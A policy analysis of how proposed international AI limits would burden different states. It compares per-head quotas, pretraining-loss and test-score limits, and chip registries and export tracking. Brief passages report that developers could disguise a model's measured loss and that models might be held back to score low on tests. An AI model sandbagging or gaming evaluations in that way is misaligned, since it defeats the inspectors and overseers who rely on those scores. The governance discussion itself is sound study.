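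The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies would have had to comply, so nobody knows how the quotas would have worked. BIS repeated one of the objectors' arguments, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. The episode suggests that states resent being ranked below their neighbors at least as much as they resent a low quota, which matters for any treaty that groups states before applying a formula.

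### A per-head threshold in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used both past use and consumption per head to set limits. Industrialized countries had to cut from their own 1986 levels, so their limits followed past use. Under Article 5, a developing country could delay its obligations by ten years if its yearly consumption of the main controlled chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per head. It had to stay below that figure during the delay.

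The threshold of 0.3 kilograms per head let people in poor countries buy refrigerators, which people in rich countries had owned for decades. It was also risky because it allowed very high total use in populous countries. China and India together had about 2 billion inhabitants in 1990, so the clause would have let them use about 600,000 tons a year, more than half of what the world had consumed in 1986. Neither joined until the parties had agreed in 1990 to help developing countries pay for substitutes.

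An AI treaty could copy the device by delaying its limits for states with few chips per head. The United States has about 91,000 H100-equivalents per million people, China 3,100 and the rest of the world 1,200. At a threshold of 2,000, China would face the limits at once and most other states would get the delay. At 4,000, China would get the delay too, even though it has the world's second-largest AI industry. Ten years is far too long a delay for this technology, because a state whose capacity grew at the recent world rate of 3.3-fold a year would grow elevenfold in just two years.

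### Equal shares or past shares: the climate dispute

The fullest debate about these formulas concerns greenhouse gases. It began in earnest with Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two Indian environmentalists. Their *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991) responded to the World Resources Institute, an American research group that had ranked India and China among the largest contributors to global warming.

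The dispute was over how to credit countries for the emissions that oceans and forests absorb. The institute gave credit in proportion to each country's emissions, so the largest emitters also got the largest credit. Agarwal and Narain gave it in proportion to population instead. On their figures, India and China emitted less than their share and bore no responsibility for the excess. They proposed letting countries sell the unused part of their share. They also objected to treating methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like exhaust from a rich family's car.

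Other defenders of equal shares worried that the rule would reward population growth. Michael Grubb (1989), in *The Greenhouse Effect: Negotiating Targets*, suggested counting only adults. Peter Singer (2002), in *One World*, preferred to fix each country's share using a population forecast, so that a higher birth rate would bring no extra permits.

Climate negotiators mostly started from past emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set industrialized countries' targets as percentages of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The European Union was to cut its emissions by 8% and the United States by 7%, though the United States never ratified the treaty. Critics call this approach "grandfathering" because it turns an existing advantage into a right.

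Few philosophers defend grandfathering outright, but some give it limited weight. In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, Luc Bovens (2011) compares emitters with people who cleared and farmed unowned land. He argues that they invested in good faith when there seemed to be enough for everyone, and that a later rule should show some respect for that investment. Carl Knight (2014), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, also treats past emissions as one consideration among several.

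Past emissions can also count against a country. In 1997, Brazil proposed that industrialized countries cut emissions in proportion to the warming they had already caused. Eric Neumayer's *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2000) argues that a country that used more than its equal share in the past should get less in the future. A base-year rule uses the same records of past emissions but gives larger allowances to countries that emitted more.

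Some critics of equal shares per person have no wish to protect the big emitters. In *Just Emissions* (2012), Simon Caney points out that people need warmth, food and transport, and that emissions are only one means to these. He sees no reason to equalize emissions separately from everything else people have. In *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009), Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that a country's population is a crude guide to how poor its people are.

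The best-known compromise is "contraction and convergence", which Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute promoted from the 1990s. Under it, countries start with their present shares and move to equal shares per head by an agreed date, while the total allowance shrinks.

This would work differently for chips, because the stock is still growing. Under a per-head formula, the United States could keep its 31.7 million H100-equivalents if the world total rose to about 750 million, 17 times today's. At 2.6-fold growth a year, that would take only three years. Shares could therefore converge through growth, without any state switching off chips, but a cap that allowed so much growth would hardly slow AI development. Under a fixed cap, other states would have to give up as much computing capacity as India gained.

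### Do people have equal claims to compute?

The moral case for equal emission shares relies partly on the fact that nobody made the atmosphere. But companies made the chips, and they or their customers paid for them. A defender of per-head limits can reply that if the world can tolerate only so much dangerous computation, a treaty would divide that limited amount, not the chips. A catastrophe would harm Nigerians as well as Americans, so it is hard to see why Americans should have 72% of the permission to risk one.

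I think this is the best argument for a per-head rule, but it supports an equal say in how much risk to accept more directly than an equal number of chips.

A per-head allowance has some further support for inference, because the computing needed grows with the number of users. A country of 200 million needs more chips for its clinics and schools than a country of 2 million, and a per-head allowance would reflect that. Training a given model takes the same amount of computing however many people use it, so a per-head allowance would give small states too little for a serious project and would not reflect their citizens' needs.

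Users don't have to live near the chips, however, as compute policy researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. If a treaty counts chips by location, a small state that serves foreign customers uses up its allowance on their computing. Counting by the user's country would be fairer to that state, but inspectors would then have to trace who was using each machine. Caney's objection also applies here, because a Nigerian patient needs a good diagnosis and may not care whether the model runs in Lagos or Virginia. The Nigerian government may care a great deal, since a foreign supplier can cut off the service.

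The allowance would also go to governments, and a per-head formula doesn't require them to share the chips, or the income from leasing them, with every citizen it counts. Agarwal and Narain's proposal has the same weakness.

The most serious difficulty with allowances based on population is safety. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents is about as dangerous in a country of 5 million people as in one of a billion. If today's stock were divided equally per person, India could in principle repeat Grok 4's training run in less than two days. The United Arab Emirates, whose share would be only 61,000 H100-equivalents, would need eight months. Roughly a hundred states have more than about 7.4 million people, and each could do it within a year with its share. Most could not soon buy or power that many chips, but the treaty would entitle them to. This division would take computing power from the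 leader while permitting far more states to train at that scale.

A per-head formula therefore makes more sense for sharing out ordinary AI use than for preventing dangerous training. A treaty could combine it with a separate ceiling on training runs, so that a larger population would entitle a state to run more inference but not to train a more capable model.

No prominent proposal for an international AI limit caps compute per person. The MIRI draft applies the same thresholds everywhere, and the Diffusion rule gave equal quotas to countries of very different sizes. The closest idea is probably "universal basic compute", which OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in 2024. Each person would receive a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. Altman meant it as a way to share the benefits of AI, and it would not limit total compute.

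## Who pays when the limit is on what a model can do?

A capability limit lets a state own as many chips as it can buy and train for as long as it likes, provided that no model is too capable. The state with the most capable model, which in late 2026 is the United States, reaches the limit first, whatever its population or stock of hardware. The burden on other states depends mostly on how inspectors would measure capability.

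Inspectors could measure what a model can do by giving the finished model tasks and scoring the results. A treaty might, for example, ban any model that completes more than an agreed share of a set of hacking tasks. Inspectors could instead use pretraining loss, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026 as a basis for common limits.

### How to calculate loss

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss on a long text, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the probability for the last word is the one the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words. Perplexity is *e* raised to the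 power of the loss.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. The loss is their average, 0.92, and the perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss, so a model breaks a limit on loss when its loss falls below the limit.

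### OpenAI's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), gives better tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning as an example of such a milestone. It also lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss.

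| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Models below 0.80 | Under 0.80 | Under 2.2 | Major advances in hacking and higher mathematics |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, perhaps with no tests to assess them |

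GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the recent model about 47%. It is hard to judge how large such steps are, because no predictor can guess every token of a text, so some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, and nobody knows how much. If the unavoidable part were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only about a sixth. Negotiators who moved a limit by a few hundredths would therefore not know how much capability they were trading away. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

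OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further on November 30. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

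Setting a limit relative to human ability would also require choosing which people to compare models with. That choice matters to countries with few specialists. If models could be somewhat better than an expert, a country with hardly any radiologists could still use AI to read its scans. If models had to stay well below expert level, that country would lose far more than one with plenty of radiologists.

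Both proposals address companies, not states. But *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published in September, had already called for mandatory safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. A treaty requiring such bars would go only slightly further.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and several objections to using loss as a limit. His main objection was that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. The data below compare loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the data by model.

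| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss floor of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's public index, so a loss limit would have missed roughly a year and a half of progress between those two models.

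These scores come from Anthropic, an interested party. Its version of the index relies mostly on internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Still, the public index gives o1 and o3 about 143 and 147, close to Anthropic's figures. The losses of OpenAI's models also support the objection. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Loss has been a better indicator of progress since then, because it fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

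Kaplan also objects that developers could cheat. They normally want the lowest possible loss, but a floor on loss would give them a reason to make it look higher. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks changes to the training setup could raise the measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

The remaining objection is that a treaty restricting only pretraining could make models less safe, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

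*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised a similar problem with laws that assume capability comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. But Pachocki proposed using loss alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's objections are strongest against a rule that uses loss alone. Kaplan also accepts that low loss shows a model has at least a certain level of capability, though high loss does not show that it is weak (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

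Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. The scheme could accompany a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a set period before using a new frontier model for AI research. An earlier Anthropic article, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

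The research measure and the waiting period would place almost no burden on most states, since those states have no company whose models do much AI research. They would also have no experience measuring such research, so they would have to rely on auditors in San Francisco.

### Who gains and who loses

None of these sources works out the effects on states, so what follows is inference from the figures.

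A capability limit stops the leader from progressing further and gives others time to catch up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If a limit prohibited losses below 0.70, OpenAI could go from 0.76 to that floor in under five months at the faster rate. Another developer, now level with GPT-4.5, would need nearly 14 months at that rate or eight years at the slower one, and the limit would not restrict it until then.

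The estimate is rough. Cotra and Denain fitted their trend to models from a single company, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration may be an artifact of the measurement.

A limit just above today's best model would let every other state try to match that model. Catching up would still take a lot of hardware at first, though better algorithms would reduce that amount each year.

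If the limit were below today's best model, the division of the burden would depend on whether companies could keep their existing models. Letting companies keep them, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would, would protect the American lead. Making companies withdraw them would put a heavy burden on the United States and on users everywhere who had come to depend on them.

Under a loss limit, developers that are good at reinforcement learning would have an advantage, because they could keep improving their models after everyone had reached the floor. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have all shown that they can do this. DeepSeek made its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. A loss limit might therefore suit China better than its smaller stock of chips would suggest. But developers would still need chips, because reinforcement learning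 takes a lot of computation when models have to attempt each task many times.

A floor on pretraining loss could help states that have never pretrained a large model. A government could download a Chinese model with public weights whose loss is above the floor, and train it on tasks that matter to its own economy. This training would not change the model's pretraining loss, so the model would stay within the limit. But anyone could also train such a model to be better at hacking.

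A ceiling on training compute lets developers with efficient methods build better models than their rivals. They would lose that advantage under a capability limit, because a rival with weaker methods could build an equally good model by buying more chips. Efficiency would then only save money. Anthropic, which trains efficiently, would therefore lose more from a switch to capability limits than a well-funded developer with ordinary methods, while a rich state that started late would benefit.

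Companies would keep working after they reached the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use a pause to find better ways to train models. A leader with many researchers and spare chips would gain more from the pause than a latecomer still working up to the limit. If the parties later loosened the limit, the leader could move ahead quickly.

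### The test text could favor some developers

A model's loss depends on how it divides text into tokens. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that models of equal ability can therefore have very different losses.

Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a text of 1,000 characters, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 225 for each. The first model divides the text into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.90. The second divides it into 200 longer tokens, so its loss per token is 1.13. A floor of 1.00 on loss per token would ban the first model and allow the second. Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes this, since both models then score 0.225.

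The choice of text is harder to correct. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured losses on their own code, so oaoage cautions that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. A company's models may be unusually good at predicting code written in that company's style. If OpenAI's code became the world's standard test text, OpenAI's models might look closer to the limit than a rival's equally capable models.

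The language of the test text could have a similar effect, and each government would want the test to use the other's language. Suppose an American model has a loss of 0.80 on English and 1.00 on Chinese, after correcting for differences in tokenization, and a Chinese model has the reverse. A floor of 0.85 on English text would ban the American model and leave the Chinese model room to improve. On a text that was half English and half Chinese, both models would have a loss of 0.90, so the same floor would allow both.

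The published curves don't show how large this effect would be. Code is less tied to one language than prose, but programmers around the world use English keywords, and many write their comments in English. A code test could also miss models that are strong in other fields. Raschka suggests that some pretraining gains may come from finding the right amount of code to include. A developer near the floor might pretrain on less code and teach the model programming later, through reinforcement learning.

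The parties could commission a new text in several languages and keep it secret so nobody could prepare for it. Inspectors would have to bring it to each developer and test the model on it as the model was before reinforcement learning, a version that companies rarely release. The test would take little computation. For a model with a trillion active parameters (the numbers it uses for each token), predicting 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, or about 14 hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed.

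### Test scores depend on the computing budget

Tests of finished models do capture reinforcement learning, but their results depend on how much computation a model may use. An AI agent working on a hard task can plan, try something, notice a mistake and start again, and each step uses more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates this effect on hacking tasks, measuring a task's length by the time a skilled human would need. When the budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of task that the best current models can complete 80% of the time rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

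So a treaty that banned models above 4 hours would allow such a model if it were tested with the smaller budget and ban it if it were tested with the larger one. Harder tasks can need even more tokens. One simulated network attack takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a health test, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

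Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so a test with a small token budget would understate the capability of the leading state's models more than that of a follower's. This gives the leading state a reason to argue for small budgets, while a state trying to catch up should want large ones.

The budget also matters after a model has passed. Two states might legally use the same model, but the one with more chips could get more capability from it by running it longer on each problem and trying more approaches at once.

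Large token budgets make testing expensive, but most governments could still afford it. If inspectors ran 100 tasks ten times each at 50 million tokens per attempt, a model with a trillion active parameters would need about 10^23 operations, 5,000 times as many as the loss calculation above. A small state could rent a thousand H100s, which would take about three days at 40% of their peak speed, though they would probably run more slowly when generating text.

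It would have more trouble finding people to write the tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. AI can't yet design the tests instead. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that staff at METR, the nonprofit evaluator where Kinniment and colleagues work, judged none of the tests that models designed for them to be useful.

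Models also did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. A limit on test scores would therefore restrict coding specialists early, and might not cover a model that was unusually good at choosing what to research.

Companies can train for particular tests too, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overrate some models as a result. Under a limit, companies would instead be tempted to hold back a model's performance. Inspectors would need enough skill to bring out a model's full abilities even when its owner wanted a low score.

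A limit on test scores also leaves developers less sure of what they are paying for. Researchers can forecast a model's loss fairly well before a large training run, but *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* describes why it is hard to forecast scores on widely used multiple-choice tests. A company could spend its whole budget on a model and then learn that the model scores above the limit and may not be used. A leading company can learn from many smaller runs and absorb such a failure, but it might end the project for a group of mid-sized states that had pooled their money for one large run.

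### Who can check a score, and who has to reveal one

A state without its own evaluators would have to trust the states or companies that wrote the tests. It could not check the losses OpenAI reports for its models without OpenAI's code and unreleased model versions. Anthropic's capability scores pose the same problem. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, uses values read off a chart because Anthropic had not published them as numbers. This dependence matters most in a dispute. If the United States accused a Brazilian developer of exceeding the limit, Brazil would want to repeat the test, which would require the tasks, the token budget and the instructions given to the model.

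Sharing the results has a downside for the developers. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. A government with secret military models would probably be more reluctant. Its rivals would learn how strong its models were if the score was near the limit, and that it was behind if the score was low.

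The evidence behind a score is often more sensitive than the score itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, one of the things Kaplan wants to track. METR had privileged access to Anthropic and could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Foreign governments reading the report would have to take METR's word for much of it, and an American company decided which evidence they could see.

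## Why does a chip registry weigh on states that import their hardware?

Under the strictest proposal for a chip registry, a state that imports its chips would need an international body's permission to receive, move or scrap them. It would also have to spread the fixed costs of compliance over very little hardware. It would bear these burdens even though a registry doesn't by itself take computing power away from anyone. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to trace a single shipment through its rules.

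### One shipment

Suppose Kenya has joined the agreement and a university in Nairobi orders 64 H100s in eight servers, worth about $2 million at 2025 prices.

Inspectors track the processors and their memory from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.

Because Kenya is a party to the agreement, its order has a presumption of approval, while an order from a state outside it would have a presumption of denial. The treaty's technical body still needs at least 14 days' notice and must approve the transfer before it goes ahead, and the United States or China can veto the body's decisions. The sending and receiving governments must also agree on the route, custody and receipt with the technical body, and inspectors may watch the transfer.

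Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) must be in a declared facility. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed this limit. Kenya therefore enters the university's cluster in its register, listing the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. States must declare their existing clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then update the register at least every 90 days.

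The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A campus in Nairobi would pass easily, but a research station two days' drive from such an airport would fail. The draft also suggests that governments avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computers. That is easy for a cloud company with dozens of data halls but hard for a country whose ministries and universities share one. Scher and colleagues accept that this rule may be more trouble than it is worth.

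If a country has too many sites to monitor, the technical body can make the government merge them. Owners of small clusters, such as a university with servers on campus, might then have to move their chips to a larger monitored center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this overly onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. That seems right for a laboratory in California, which could probably find a center nearby under the same laws. But a country with no large center would have to build one or host its chips abroad, where a foreign government could cut off access.

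Once the chips are running, the university must accept continuous checks, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. If the technical body decides it can't tell what the chips are doing, the university must switch them off. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed, and the university needs permission to sell the parts. Importing a replacement is a new transfer, which requires another 14 days' notice. A large data center can keep spares on site, but a university with eight servers may not be able to afford any.

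### What different states give up

The United States has the most to register, about 32 million of the world's 44 million H100-equivalents. Its companies would have to reveal how they connect their chips, which rivals would like to know. They would also need approval to move chips from Texas to Ohio. But unlike Kenya, the United States could answer a Chinese veto with one of its own, as it could with training runs.

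The draft also allows lighter inspections at sites that matter to national security, such as an intelligence agency's data center. Scher and colleagues admit that other states might see this as unfair. A small state could ask for the same treatment, but the technical body would decide whether to grant it.

Chip makers face different restrictions, and Taiwan's position is the most awkward. Its main chip company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Under the draft, any transfer of equipment for making AI chips needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which considers whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. China is on the council, so if Taiwan came under this rule, China could stop TSMC from equipping a new AI chip factory. If Taiwan instead counted as a non-party, the draft would presume that such transfers should be denied. The consent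 rule would also give China and the United States a say over sales by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines.

Scher and colleagues don't expect Taiwan to sign the agreement, but they hope it will declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for chips would have to settle the equipment question. Taiwan would have strong bargaining power, because nobody could track new chips reliably without its cooperation.

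An importer with a few clusters has no such leverage. Nearly all its chips cross a border before it can use them, and the exporting state can usually find another buyer.

States that only rent computing power abroad have nothing to register and no inspectors to host. The draft would let even non-parties rent chips in member states, though Scher and colleagues say the parties could later ban this. The registry would affect renters indirectly, since the data centers they use might have to declare what their customers are running.

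For example, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that data centers outside the United States have needed an American license since November 19, 2026 if they supply more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That is about 760 H100s by the measure used in the AI Diffusion rule. A Chinese company can therefore lose access to machines in Malaysia because of an American rule.

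The host country can lose business too. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business".

### Fixed costs and costs that grow with the hardware

Some compliance costs rise with the number of chips, such as recording serial numbers and certifying destruction. Others depend on the number of sites, because each one needs cameras and someone to receive inspectors. The cost of a national authority, with its lawyers, database and contact office, hardly depends on either. If *F* is the yearly cost of the authority, *S* the cost per site, *v* the cost per chip, *s* the number of sites and *n* the number of chips, then:

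Yearly cost per chip = *v* + (*F* + *S* × *s*) ÷ *n*

The following example uses invented amounts: $3 million a year for the authority, $200,000 for each site and $10 for each H100-equivalent.

| | Largest owner | Mid-sized importer | Small importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 30 million | 200,000 | 500 |
| Declared sites | 3,000 | 20 | 5 |
| National authority | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
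| All sites | $600 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| All chips | $300 million | $2 million | $5,000 |
| Total per year | $903 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| Per H100-equivalent | $30 | $45 | $8,010 |

Although the largest owner pays more than 200 times as much in total, the small importer pays about 270 times as much per chip. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, compliance would cost the small importer a quarter of the value of its hardware every year, compared with 0.1% for the largest owner.

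Moving the small importer's five clusters into one building would cut its bill by only a fifth, because most of the money goes to the authority. Cutting the authority's budget from $3 million to $300,000 a year would help more, but the small importer would still pay $2,610 per chip, 87 times as much as the largest owner. With a $3 million budget, a state would need about 9,600 H100-equivalents before the authority's annual cost fell below 1% of the hardware's price.

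The 16-chip threshold determines how many states face these burdens. Scher and colleagues think it might have to fall to 8, which would cover anyone with two standard servers instead of three. They also describe a staged start, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the rules within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 within the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would give small holders more time to prepare, but Scher and colleagues worry that it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

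There is little research on how much a chip registry would burden importing states. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey by Koopmanschap and Barten, compares eight sets of proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and four include a way to shut chips off, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues would require owners to move their chips into monitored facilities. The survey concludes that tracking new chips is technically feasible today, but it expressly does not assess "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions," so it leaves open whether importing governments would accept the terms.

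### Making imports conditional

A supplier can also make registration a condition of sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the states that make advanced AI chips would sell large quantities only to states that follow certain safeguards. An international AI agency would help write the safeguards and check compliance. The proposal is modeled on the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards.

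The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Chips get unique identities and a registry tracks them from factory to destruction.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. New chips include security features, which might verify their location or allow remote enforcement.
4. States that stay outside the safeguards can no longer import large quantities of the most advanced chips.

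Importers would have little to do in the first phase. Belfield thinks the registry could begin with reports from just six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Most of the burden on importers would come in the last phase, when each importing state would need a certified system for regulating frontier AI. Even a state with no frontier developer would have to pass laws and train officials to supervise such companies.

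The threat of withholding chips is strong because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within a few years. Stockpiling therefore helps only briefly, and a state that failed an assessment would soon fall behind even if it kept all its hardware. It could regain access to new chips by complying.

Belfield's proposal would burden the university in Nairobi less than the draft treaty would, because 64 chips would probably not count as a large quantity. It would weigh more on states that are buying chips for huge data centers. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that "could chafe" under the restriction. Belfield also expects critics to object, as they do to the NPT, that it unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not.

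The international agency's membership could make this worse. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. In that case, importers elsewhere would have to meet standards written largely by their suppliers and those suppliers' allies.

The burden of the condition depends on what an importer could buy without it. Belfield points out that American export controls already deny China advanced chips, so an agreement that offered a way to qualify for them would leave China better off. (The United States has since allowed some sales of H200 chips case by case, but not of the newer Blackwell generation.) The same condition would be a new burden for a country that can already buy what it needs.

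The technology for the later phases isn't ready either. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that Belfield's proposal and similar ones depend on tools that governments can't yet rely on. For example, a tamper-resistant counter of a chip's operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, verification would depend more on inspectors, who intrude more on the host state.

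Verifying a chip's location remotely would be less intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how servers in known places could send a chip messages and measure how long each reply takes. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, since the signal has to go there and back. Nobody has to enter the building, and the check may reveal only the chip's general location. But this method would require more secure chips than today's, while inspectors could start counting chips immediately.

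### American tracking rules

The United States is close to requiring that advanced AI chips be tracked after export, for example through location checks or inventories. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department impose this requirement. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and by July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

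On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The act will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 4 it had not passed and the final text was still to come.

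An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the department a year to require location verification before anyone exports a covered chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore apply American law to a Malaysian company selling its servers to another Malaysian company, but it would not cover a sale between two companies in Texas. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a law like this would put the tracking burden on the other 28%.

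The accepted methods might also favor American companies abroad. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allows on-site audits, location checks by timed signals, or periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that securely controls the chips. Under that draft, an American cloud company operating in Kuala Lumpur could certify its own chips, while a local competitor would need an audit or a signal check. The final text may drop this distinction, but the Diffusion rule had a similar one.

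The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

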